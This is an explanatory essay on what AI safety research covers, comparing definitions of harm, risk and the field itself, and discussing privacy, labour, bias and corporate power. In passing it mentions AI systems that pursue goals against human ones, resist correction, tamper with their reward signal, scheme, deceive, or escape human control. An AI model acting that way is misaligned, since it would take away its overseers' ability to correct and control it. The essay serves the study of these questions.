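# What AI safety research is and which harms it aims to prevent: privacy, labour, bias and corporate power

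## Harm, risk and safety, and who can be harmed

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing harm. People in the field test models for dangerous behaviour, look for ways to make systems do what their developers intend, study how AI fails in hospitals and on roads, and advise governments on rules. They work in universities, AI companies, charities and state institutes, and they disagree about which harms the field should address. Some include every harm from AI, some mainly very large harms from more capable future systems, and some any harm that the methods of safety engineering can handle. They therefore dispute whether the field covers misuse of personal data, exploitation of workers, bias, and corporate power that nobody can check.

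Some of the disagreement is about facts and some is about values, but a surprising amount arises because researchers, regulators and companies use "harm", "hazard", "risk" and "safety" in different senses, sometimes within a single document.

### From hazard to harm

A harm is a setback to the interests of a person, group or organisation, or damage to society or the environment. An interest is anything someone has a stake in, such as health, money, reputation or control over private information. The phrase "setback to interests" comes from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, though statutes often define harm differently. A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to harm. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity.

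When a driverless car misreads a "slow down" sign in fog, the misreading is a hazard. It may cause no harm, because the road is empty or a second sensor makes the car brake. If the car hits a cyclist, the injury is the harm. The risk depends on how often fog, a misreading and a cyclist coincide, and on how badly cyclists are hurt when they do.

A setback also implies a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Suppose a diagnostic program misses one tumour in twenty. Whether patients are worse off depends on how many tumours their doctors would have missed, and that figure is hard to get. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists this lack of a human baseline among the difficulties of measuring risk in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). A baseline is hard to establish because AI systems carry out tasks differently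 from people.

### Habli's definition, term by term

In *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025), Ibrahim Habli, who works on the safety of autonomous systems at the University of York, defined AI safety as "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The definition follows a tradition that goes back at least to William Lowrance's 1976 book on acceptable risk.

The phrase "freedom from" defines safety as the absence of something. Habli also defines it positively, as "protection from" unacceptable risk, and treats protection as the means of achieving freedom. People must keep adjusting protective measures as conditions change. Nobody can be certain of having this freedom, so an engineer can only state a degree of confidence and show the grounds for it. This is often done in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

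The definition includes *risk* because complex technology is rarely harmless, so almost nothing would count as safe if safety meant freedom from all harm. Habli gives the usual formula for risk, likelihood multiplied by severity, but stresses that it depends on uncertain judgements, such as how good the training data is and how people will really use a product, so risk is not an objective quantity. These judgements are harder to make for general-purpose models. An engineer can list the ways a sign-reader might fail, but a hospital that builds a service on a large language model often has too little access to the model and its training data to estimate how likely a harmful answer is.

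Disputes about the field arise from different understandings of *harm*. Two people can accept the definition and still disagree about whether a biased hiring program is a safety problem. Safety engineers traditionally used the word to mean physical injury, then extended it to property damage and, more recently, to damage to psychological health and the environment. Habli notes that some writers on AI stretch the term to include discrimination, misinformation, invasion of privacy and threats to democratic institutions. Habli considers these significant whether they belong to AI safety or to the wider field of responsible AI, and wants safety engineers to take them into account where they are causally relevant.

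*Caused by* covers direct and indirect causes. Software that steers a car acts on the world directly, while a program that advises a doctor acts through the doctor, who makes the final decision. Causes can also arise much earlier. For example, a model might recommend an unsafe medicine because its training data contained promotional marketing. Because large models are opaque, investigators may find it hard to trace the harm to such a cause, and then to assign responsibility for it.

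The phrase *the use of* ties safety to a setting. A triage program that is safe in a clinic with enough nurses may be unsafe in one that bought it to make up for a shortage of them. Read strictly, the phrase excludes harm that occurs before anybody uses the finished model. For example, data workers, who are paid to label or filter training material, may suffer from months of viewing violent images. Habli's account of causation includes "upstream data collection practices", however, which suggests a broader reading. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by defining AI risk to include mishaps in building AI as well as in deploying it.

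According to Habli, *AI* adds two difficulties, opacity and under-specification. Under-specification is the gap between what people want from a system and what they manage to write down as a requirement. For example, a team can test "classify traffic signs" but has very little to check in "be a helpful assistant".

That leaves *unacceptable*, which an example with numbers explains better than a definition.

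### Two systems with the same expected loss

System A is certain to cost 1,000 people €100 each. It might be a billing program that overcharges them. System B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing €100 million of damage, and otherwise does none. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss:

- System A: 1 × (1,000 × €100) = €100,000
- System B: 1/1,000 × €100,000,000 = €100,000

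The risks are equal under the simple formula. But the loss under A is always €100,000, so it has no spread. Under B the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is €100 million × √(0.001 × 0.999), or about €3.2 million, which is some thirty times the expected loss. The operator of B sees nothing go wrong in 999 cases out of 1,000. If the 1 in 1,000 is a yearly chance, B has a 99% chance of a clean record after ten years, so a clean record is weak evidence that B is safe.

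Software risk is worse when many organisations run copies of the same model, because the copies can all fail together. If 1,000 organisations each run a version of B and the versions fail independently, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999^1,000, about 63%, and the typical disaster costs €100 million. If they all run one model with the same hidden flaw, the chance of disaster stays at 1 in 1,000, but the cost rises to €100 billion. The expected loss is €100 million in both cases.

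The average also doesn't show who bears the loss. Suppose B's damage would fall on the same 1,000 people, at €100,000 each. The expected loss per person is then €100 under both systems. But on the common assumption that well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, someone with savings of €120,000 should pay up to about €215 to avoid B's gamble, more than double its expected cost. For someone with €150 in the bank, A's certain €100 is a serious loss. It is also too small to justify hiring a lawyer, which is one reason such losses can go on for years.

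If B's operator has total assets of €10 million and no insurance, it can lose at most €10 million, so its own expected loss is €10,000. The other €90,000 of expected loss falls on the victims, or on the state if it compensates them. A manager who counts only the company's losses will therefore underestimate B's expected harm by a factor of ten.

This is why Habli insists on asking to whom a risk is acceptable, "and given what else", meaning the benefits and the alternatives. Habli calls acceptability a social notion, not a technical one, and argues that affected people or representatives they trust, such as regulators, should take part in the decision. The American framework is less demanding. It defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness "to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives", but does not specify how much risk is too much. Where no guidelines exist, organisations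 are to define a reasonable level themselves. Under the framework, if severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should still stop until someone can manage the risk. But NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework's first chapter, also observes that the risk remaining after an organisation has taken its precautions directly affects users and communities, so other people bear much of the risk the organisation chooses to tolerate.

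Many of the disputed harms are frequent but modest for each person, while other researchers worry about catastrophes. An expected-loss calculation can put both on one scale, but it can't determine how much weight to give to how widely a harm is spread, the poverty of the victims or their lack of a say.

### People, organisations and wider systems

Vice reports that the NIST framework sorts the victims of AI into people, organisations and ecosystems, where "ecosystem" covers economic systems as well as natural ones.

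Harm to people includes harm to one person's rights or safety, to a group, and to society at large. If a fraud-detection program wrongly flags a man and his benefits stop, it has harmed him as an individual. If the program wrongly flags immigrants twice as often as other people, it also harms immigrants as a group. NIST warns that the people harmed are not always users of the system, and this man may never have heard of the program.

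For organisations, *Framing AI risks*, a summary of the framework's categories, lists damage to business operations and reputation, security breaches, and monetary loss. A hospital whose scheduling software double-books its operating theatres loses money and working time, and perhaps its reputation. Its examples of harm to ecosystems include damage to the natural environment and to the "global financial system, supply chain, or interrelated systems". Trading programs that all sell in response to the same signal could damage the financial system, which would also harm people who own no shares.

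Harm to organisations is worth recording separately from harm to people, because reducing one can increase the other. When a company leaks its customers' data, the customers face identity theft and the company faces fines and bad press. If the company hides the leak, it suffers less, but its customers suffer more because they do not know to change their passwords. A risk register that adds the two harms together can show a lower total when the company hides the leak, even though its customers are worse off.

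Version 1.0 of the framework, from January 2023, is still the latest finished version. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for "super intelligence". NIST changes the first digit of the version number only for a major revision. According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Version 1.0 names the environment and the planet among the victims and treats discrimination as a harm to groups, so this instruction could affect which victims the framework lists, a choice that is therefore partly political.

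### Accidents, misuse and structural harm

Harms also differ by intent. Habli classes an unintended harm as an accident or incident, and a malicious one as a security event. The car that misreads a sign has an accident. A fraudster who clones a woman's voice to get money out of her parents commits misuse, and the cloning software may have worked perfectly. Intent alone does not make a harm wrong, because a surgeon cuts a patient on purpose and with good reason.

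Some harms involve neither a malfunction nor ill intent. In a 2019 essay, *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe drew attention to these harms by adding "structure" as a category of risk alongside accidents and misuse. For example, every large employer in a city might buy the same program for screening job applications. The program predicts performance fairly well, and each employer benefits from it. Before, an applicant whom one employer wrongly rejected still had a chance with the next, but now one mistaken score shuts that person out of all of them. The harm comes from the pattern of rejections, none of which would be a scandal by itself. Structural harm like this is often also systemic harm, which is widespread harm to communities or institutions that nobody can trace to a single event or output.

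Testing catches accidents, and limits on access can stop some misuse, but neither does much for the rejected applicant, who needs employers to use different programs or a law that gives applicants a second look. Reporting schemes can also miss structural harms like this one, because there may be no incident to report. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), an account of a meeting with more than 400 participants, covers attacks on AI systems and harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions".

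Real cases mix the categories. A thief may extract medical records from a chatbot (misuse) because the model memorised them (a malfunction). The developer may have collected those records in haste because its rivals were doing the same (a structural cause). Someone who assigns the case to one category will probably fix only one of its causes.

### Two ways of sorting harms

Renee Shelby and colleagues, in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023), reviewed computing research and sorted the harms it described into five types, based on how they affect people. Slattery and colleagues, a group centred on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built the MIT AI Risk Repository, a common index to existing lists of AI risks. The table sets the five types beside the nearest headings in the MIT index. The examples and the matching are approximate.

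| Type in Shelby and colleagues | Example | Nearest MIT heading |
|---|---|---|
| Representational: demeaning, stereotyping or erasing a group | An image generator draws every nurse as a woman | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation |
| Allocative: unfair denial of a good | A lending program turns down creditworthy people from one district | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation |
| Quality of service: a product works worse for some groups | Dictation software fails on a regional accent | Unequal performance across groups |
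| Interpersonal: damage to privacy, well-being or relations between people | A man uses AI tools to track a former partner | Compromise of privacy; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| Social system: damage to politics, culture, the economy or the environment | Fabricated news undermines trust in an election | Misinformation; socioeconomic and environmental harm |

MIT's index puts representational harm, such as an insulting picture, under the same heading as allocative harm, such as a refused loan, although the two call for different evidence and remedies. But it also has headings that Shelby and colleagues do not include, such as AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones.

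*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) began with 777 risks from 43 published lists. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced Version 4 in December 2025, and the journal article of March 2026 counts 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The cause table classifies risks by who or what caused them, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether they arose before or after deployment. The domain table sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

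In the cause table, Slattery and colleagues attribute 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to human decisions. The remaining fifth or so covers unclear cases and interactions between people and AI, and presumably includes many structural harms. Only 13% of the risks arise before deployment, while 62% arise after it. This matters for data workers, who are mostly harmed before deployment.

All four disputed harms appear in the domain table. Privacy and bias have their own subdomains, "power centralization" covers much of the worry about corporate power, and the entry on employment quality mentions "exploitative dependencies between workers and their employers". In the 2024 edition, 63% of the documents discussed unfair discrimination and 46% discussed AI pursuing its own goals. So people who list AI risks do not generally leave out the disputed harms. But the repository's label "AI system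 safety, failures, and limitations" applies to only one of the seven domains, and that domain does not include bias or privacy. The percentages also measure how often authors mention a subject, which is poor evidence of how much harm it does.

The repository contains no risks by the strict definition, because it records neither likelihood nor severity, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge. Its domain table lists harms, such as "environmental harm", together with hazards, such as "lack of transparency", which is a hazard because an opaque program may never hurt anyone. The mixture partly reflects the source material, which the compilers tried to copy word for word.

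Other lists have the same fault. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, found "inadequate fail-safes" among the harms in a Microsoft taxonomy, and "security breaches" next to monetary loss in a paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. A missing fail-safe has not yet harmed anyone. A breach is the cause of the monetary loss, so readers may count one event twice if the two are listed separately. Pownall and Kanayama suspect that companies benefit from this confusion, because talk of risk makes damage that has already happened sound speculative. But they also describe risks as negative impacts that "will occur" and harms as damage that has already occurred, which wrongly turns the distinction into one between future and past. System A's overcharges next month are certain, and they are harms even though they haven't happened yet. A risk may never lead to harm, but people can still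 reasonably object to being exposed to it.

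## Three definitions of AI safety research

People who agree about what harm and risk are can still disagree about which research belongs to AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compared three definitions of the field. They took up the subject because a field's boundary influences what its members read, which projects get money and which experts governments consult when they write rules.

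### The definitions and who uses them

Under the broad definition, a project is AI safety research if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this the Safety Conception and defend it. Because a project qualifies by its aim, the definition includes failed attempts to reduce harm but not projects that reduce it only by accident. It also covers development, so it includes harm people suffer while a company is still building a system.

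Many organisations describe the field in roughly this way. *What is AI Safety?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, defines it as the field that ensures AI systems "behave reliably and don't cause harm". IBM's *What is AI safety?* lists bias and privacy alongside loss of control. In November 2023, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity (Chen, 2023, *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*).

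Under the catastrophic definition, AI safety research is only or mainly about very large harms from future, more capable systems. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Häggström (2024) describes safety research as focusing mainly on what happens once AI can rival humanity for control, and assigns bias, privacy, deepfakes and energy use to a neighbouring field, AI ethics. Some people in this tradition set a very low bar for the word "safe". *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people, as safe if deploying it carries no more than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. This standard is far lower than Habli's freedom from unacceptable risk, and it makes sense only to someone who thinks the likely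 alternative is that everyone dies.

The engineering definition assumes that safety engineering has distinctive methods, and it counts work as AI safety research to the extent that the work applies them to AI. A safety engineer lists the ways a system could cause harm, estimates how likely each one is and recommends ways to reduce the risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini see this definition in a 2023 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, who proposed an approach inspired by system safety and hoped that it would bring the ethics and safety communities together. But in the passage Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote, Weidinger and colleagues recommend a shared method without claiming that work must use it to count as AI safety research. Few researchers seem to hold that stricter view.

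Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) come closer to a definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Their research agenda, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, applies "the classic safety engineering framework" to AI development: specify the desired behaviour, design a system to match, and verify that it does. They cover only technical research on general-purpose AI, leaving out policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars. They set these limits for their own agenda and don't say where the whole field ends.

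### The definition people profess and the one they act on

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many AI safety researchers say they use the broad definition but act on a narrower one. Their argument borrows a distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. A group's manifest concept is the one its members think they apply, and its operative concept is the one that determines how they classify cases. If a clinic says it sees patients in order of need, but its receptionist goes by who phoned first, then need is the clinic's manifest concept of priority and the time of the call is its operative one.

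In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute writes as an insider that people worried about human extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to gain legitimacy. The term also covered ordinary problems, such as how to stop self-driving cars from crashing. As this wider meaning spread, some of them promoted the term "AI existential safety" to get the original meaning back. If this account is right, the gap between what the field professed and what it practised appeared early and was partly deliberate.

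Most of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own evidence consists of quotations. For example, they point out that Wikipedia's article defines AI safety as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks. This shows people endorsing two definitions at once, but their publications are better evidence of which one they act on.

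Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract. Only 11% of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned harm that AI causes to people or social groups, against 78% of the ethics papers. This gap is partly a product of the sorting, so it doesn't prove that researchers fail to act on the broad definition. Silva deliberately used a narrow definition, under which safety means aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and classified research on social bias as ethics unless it treated bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models.

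The catastrophic definition doesn't describe these papers well either. Only 28 (1.3%) were mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. That count may leave out other work motivated by fear of catastrophe, such as research on how to supervise very capable systems, the subject of another 113 papers. Still, 72% of the safety papers dealt with interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended, and 37% described no harm. People at these conferences seem to recognise safety research largely by its techniques.

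Companies are more selective about which harms their rules cover. Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out when they must add safeguards to a model or hold it back. Silva notes that these frameworks mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most don't say when a risk of discrimination would require such action. NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks are exceptions. So a company can describe safety broadly on its website and still have binding rules only for catastrophic risks.

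### A review of 383 papers

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined whether published research fits the popular view that AI safety is about extinction. They searched two databases of academic papers, Web of Science and Scopus, finishing on 1 November 2023. Papers had to include a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete". The search found 2,666 papers, and citation tracing that started from 11 influential papers added another 117.

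The reviewers then dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe algorithms, and papers too tied to one application to offer general lessons. That left 383, about 14% of the total. They sorted the risks into eight types, given here from the most to the least common:

1. Noise and outliers: the system fails on mislabelled, corrupted or unusual data.
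2. Lack of monitoring: people can't see how the system reaches its outputs, or don't notice when it violates a principle such as privacy.
3. System misspecification: the designers misunderstood what the system should do, or made poor choices in building it.
4. Lack of control enforcement: the system pursues goals that differ from people's preferences.
5. Unsafe exploration: a system that learns by trial and error tries something dangerous.
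6. Adversarial attacks: someone crafts misleading inputs or poisons the training data.
7. Non-stationary distributions: the world changes after training, and the system doesn't adapt.
8. Undesirable behaviour: the system resists correction or tampers with its own reward signal. The few papers on existential risk are also here.

Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, reports that a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical fixes. Kasirzadeh concludes that AI safety is the newest branch of systems safety, after fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and that legislators can require systems to avoid specific, observable failures without first agreeing on how likely extinction is.

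The review shows that researchers have done a great deal of safety work with no connection to extinction. It is weaker evidence about the field's overall shape, because the search words favoured technical work. A study of data workers' wages would seldom use the word "robust", and a study of how AI companies lobby governments would have little reason to mention alignment. No search term concerned labour, fairness or power, and the rule about safe algorithms would probably have excluded most papers on those topics that the search did find. Their absence from the eight types is therefore weak evidence about how much research exists on labour or corporate power, or about whether it belongs to AI safety.

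The method is also biased against the catastrophic definition. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out online forums such as LessWrong, where much of the debate about extinction takes place, and most papers that had not been peer reviewed. Their search is old for such a fast-growing field. Silva counted 160 safety papers at the ten conferences in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025.

In a follow-up, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. Some subjects appeared almost only in the ethics papers: algorithmic management (the use of software to assign, monitor, pay, discipline or dismiss workers), people's lack of recourse against automated decisions, and the collection of data without consent. Researchers who study these harms evidently seldom publish their work as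 safety research. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assigned papers to a field mainly by where they appeared or who wrote them, so the comparison doesn't show which field these subjects should belong to. The safety papers have become more similar to the ethics papers over the years, although some of that may be because AI writing tools make all academic prose sound alike.

### Five cases

The definitions classify research, so the test in each case is whether work to prevent the problem would count as AI safety research.

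| Problem | Broad definition | Catastrophic definition | Engineering definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring model ranks women lower | Yes | No | Yes, if any kind of harm will do |
| A chatbot reveals a private phone number | Yes | No, though some of the same research may count | Yes |
| A data worker is underpaid, and the system works perfectly | Yes, if low pay is a harm | No | Mostly no |
| A firm uses reliable AI to escape accountability | In part | No, unless its power becomes vast | No |
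| A future system escapes human control | Yes | Yes | In part |

An engineer can treat the hiring model's lower ranking of equally qualified women as a failure to meet a requirement, measure it and test a correction. But *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists physical, environmental and psychological harms as the concern of safety engineers, and missing out on a job is none of these. The case therefore fits the engineering definition only if that definition depends on the method used, whatever the kind of harm. The Singapore agenda, oddly, leaves out a specialised hiring model but covers a general-purpose chatbot that ranks the same applicants in the same way.

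To keep a model from leaking the phone number, a developer can remove such numbers from the training data, attack the model to see what it reveals, and filter its answers. One leaked number is not a catastrophe, but the same techniques might stop a model from reproducing instructions for a weapon, so someone who holds the catastrophic definition could accept much of the research even if they have no interest in the phone number. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a similar point about hate speech and bomb-making instructions, both of which language models learn from their training text.

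The underpaid data worker is a harder case, because nothing is wrong with the product. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that a safety evaluation might look at harms to workers in the data pipeline, and the word "development" in their definition allows for this. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, also defines safety broadly, but its definition concerns harm that results from "a system's outcomes". That phrase excludes low pay, which is not an outcome of the system.

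Whether very low pay counts as harm also depends on the baseline. It is a harm compared with a fair wage, but it may not be compared with unemployment, because a worker with no better job to go to may be better off with a low wage than with none. If unemployment is the baseline, the company has exploited the worker without causing harm, so the broad definition, which covers only harm, leaves the case out. Safety engineers could help with part of the problem by limiting how long people look at violent images, much as factories limit exposure to noise, but testing the finished model would not show that the pay is too low.

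An insurer could escape accountability by using an accurate program to decide claims. When customers ask why a claim failed, the insurer tells them that the program decided, and the software company tells them that the insurer set the rules. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety as a system's property of avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes", but this outcome benefits the insurer and so may not be unintended. The program also meets its specification, so an engineer has nothing to repair. The broad definition covers customers who lose money because they can't get a mistake corrected. It is less clear whether it covers a customer whose claim was rightly refused but who still can't find out why.

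The central example for the catastrophic definition is a future system that escapes human control. The broad definition covers it too, because research can aim to prevent a harm that has never happened. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the engineering definition handles it badly. They argue that traditional safety engineering has no counterpart to an autonomous agent with its own goals, and that theoretical work on why such an agent might seek power does not use engineering methods. They slightly overstate the first point, since Bengio and colleagues include loss-of-control risk assessment, monitoring and intervention in an agenda with an engineering structure. But the engineering definition does exclude the theoretical work on power-seeking.

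### The argument for the broad definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend the broad definition even though they think researchers often don't follow it. Their method is conceptual engineering, which means working out what a concept ought to be by asking what people need it for. The argument has four premises:

1. A good definition explains what makes recognised examples of AI safety research a single field.
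2. The broad definition explains this better than any narrower or wider one.
3. A good definition also helps to reduce harm from AI, since it influences which projects get money and which experts governments consult.
4. A research community that followed the broad definition would reduce harm more than one that followed any other.

It is reasonable to fit a definition to recognised examples, but the result depends on which examples are chosen. Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat theoretical work on power-seeking agents as central. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's review, the closest of the eight types to this work was the least common, though the review covered mostly peer-reviewed papers. A critic who started from a list dominated by work on noisy data and adversarial attacks might well arrive at the engineering definition.

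The claim about unity still has some force. A philosopher who studies power-seeking and a programmer who detects unusual inputs have little in common except that both hope to prevent harm from AI. A definition strictly limited to catastrophe would exclude much everyday work on present models, and one strictly limited to engineering would exclude the philosopher. But people who hold the catastrophic definition usually say the field is "mainly" about catastrophe, and they can include experiments on present models as preparation for future ones.

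Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this relies on the extra assumption that lessons from present systems will carry over to future ones. They add that two teams could run similar experiments and only the team that mentioned future systems would get credit. Their own definition has the same weakness. Suppose two teams find a way to stop models from memorising their training text, one to protect privacy and the other to get better test scores. Only the first team aims to reduce harm, so only that team is doing AI safety research, even if the results are identical.

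They also claim that a wider definition would lose its unity, which seems doubtful. Häggström describes ethics and safety together as systematic thinking about AI's consequences and how to make them good. This description covers benefits as well as harms, and it is about as unified as harm prevention.

The third premise, that a definition affects how much harm occurs, is plausible but hard to measure. If a narrow focus on catastrophe took attention away from other harms, AI ethics would likely have lost attention and resources in 2023, when prominent scientists publicly warned of extinction. Häggström cites a study by Grunewald that found both instead grew substantially during the rest of that year. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first encountered AI safety concerns showed more support for tackling problems in AI ethics. Häggström considers neither study conclusive, and many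 other things changed in 2023.

The fourth premise is nearly true by definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities that rank projects by how much harm they expect them to prevent. The community that follows the broad definition uses only that criterion, while one of the others automatically favours work on future catastrophes and the other favours engineering. If all the rankings are accurate, the unrestricted community can't prevent less harm than the others, because it can choose any project that they can. The same reasoning would work for any goal and any restriction.

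Real communities misjudge projects, though, and specialists may misjudge them less often. Suppose there are two areas, future catastrophes and present harms, with two projects in each. In each area one project would prevent 100 units of harm and the other would prevent none. There is enough money for two projects. The expected results are:

- One panel with perfect judgement in both areas: 2 × 100 = 200
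- One panel of generalists that funds a project in each area and picks the good one 60% of the time: 2 × 0.6 × 100 = 120
- One panel of catastrophe specialists that controls all the money, and so funds both projects in its own area: 100
- Two specialist panels, one for each area, that each pick the good project 90% of the time: 2 × 0.9 × 100 = 180

The generalists do better than one group of specialists with all the money, and worse than two groups that share it. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how the dispute depends on the way the money is divided. A narrow definition does damage if it determines how the whole budget is spent. Harding and Kirk-Giannini have not shown that one broad field would do better than two narrow fields that are each adequately funded.

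They could fairly answer that a broad field can contain specialists, as medicine contains heart surgeons, but some of their recommendations go further. They want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear in the same venues, and they want AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. To justify this, they would need evidence that the separation is harmful. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics, but it did not measure whether this separation is harmful. About half of the researchers in the paper's network had used the vocabulary of both fields in their papers, so the two groups are less far apart than the 83.1% figure suggests.

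Silva gives a better example of the problem with separating the fields. Several papers, published as ethics research, found that methods for making language models less toxic harmed speakers of African American English. A safety team that read only safety papers could miss a harm caused by its own methods. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn in their follow-up that problems involving both fields are missed in this way when one group handles fairness and the other handles alignment.

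The imagined communities also leave out politics. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, complained that using the term so broadly confuses the survival of civilisation with arguments about diversity in AI-generated pictures. According to *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, the Trump administration and technology interests have exploited this association to dismiss worries about unemployment and extinction as well. A broad label can therefore make some harms harder to prevent. But companies can use a narrow label for safetywashing, talking about distant catastrophes while they resist regulation.

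Ranking all projects together requires comparing a leaked phone number with a small chance of extinction, and expected loss is only part of that comparison. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophes would not rank above other work, but the broad definition would still hold if it did.

### Whether power fits the language of harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's remarks about power are in tension. Early in their paper they list the "private concentration of power and resources" among subjects that clearly belong to AI safety under the broad definition. Later, to show that the definition is not so broad as to be trivial, they give research on power and legitimacy as an example of AI research that falls outside it. The questions in this research, they write, "are not naturally posed in the language of harm reduction". They also describe proposals for accountability as mainly about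 justice for people harmed by AI.

The insurer example shows how both statements could be true. Suppose the insurer's director is fair-minded and the program refuses only claims that deserve refusal. No customer has lost money, but if the director changed the rules, the customers could do nothing about it. This lack of any check on the insurer is a hazard, and research on how to remove it fits the broad definition, just as research on faulty brakes does before anyone has crashed. On this view, concentrated power belongs to AI safety because of the harm it may cause.

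A customer might instead object that nobody gave the insurer the right to decide unchallenged, however well it decides. This objection concerns legitimacy, and it would remain even if the chance of bad treatment fell to zero. The broad definition could include it if having a say in important decisions counted as one of a person's interests, since losing that say would then be a setback in itself. But almost any objection to how a company uses its power would then become an AI safety problem once software was involved, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini would lose their main example of something outside the field. It is more natural to read the broad definition as covering the dangers of corporate power and leaving its legitimacy to political philosophy and law.

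Accountability is harder to classify. When a court makes the insurer compensate a customer, it does justice for a past harm, but the prospect of paying also gives insurers a reason to be careful. Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow one project to belong to several fields, so they can count research on liability as AI safety research to the extent that it aims at prevention. One comment in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which drew on the judgements of more than 270 experts, describes the centralisation of power as difficult to reverse "through technical interventions alone", because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits. If so, much of the useful research will come from lawyers, economists and political scientists, whom the engineering definition would mostly leave out.

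## Whether safety methods can handle psychological and social harms

Safety engineers developed their methods in industries where a mistake could kill people. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, the methods spread through nuclear power, aviation and similar fields. The machines mostly followed fixed rules and had few links to other systems, so engineers could understand how they worked. The methods aimed to prevent death, injury and damage to property, and later damage to the environment. It helps that people seldom disagree about whether harm occurred after a crash or a fire.

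Engineers paid attention to people's mental states mostly because they could cause accidents. A cockpit display crowded with information can slow a pilot's reactions, so designers simplify it, more to prevent a crash than to spare the pilot stress. Mental and social effects are harder to treat as a side issue when a chatbot discusses people's troubles with them every night, or when one hiring program screens applicants for a whole industry.

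### How the meaning of safety widened

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes the change with an idea from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to cover more over time. In the 1970s "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a child against a weaker one. The word then spread sideways to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or sending cruel messages online. It also spread downwards to milder behaviour, including acts that were neither repeated nor intended.

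Fearnley and Habli say the meaning of "safety" has widened to include other kinds of harm, such as existential risk and systemic injustice like biased lending. It has also widened to include less severe harm, extending from trauma and other severe psychological injury to anxiety, low mood and emotional wellbeing in general. They think AI itself drove much of this change, because it can cause harms that older machines could not.

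Existential risk fits this scheme awkwardly. Extinction means everyone dies, and safety engineers have always counted deaths as harm. Fearnley and Habli classify existential risk as a new kind of harm partly because the term also covers the loss of human agency and of humanity's capacity to create value. That label fits those losses, but extinction itself differs from a plane crash in scale and in how speculative its causes are. Someone who wants to limit safety to physical harm can therefore accept research on extinction.

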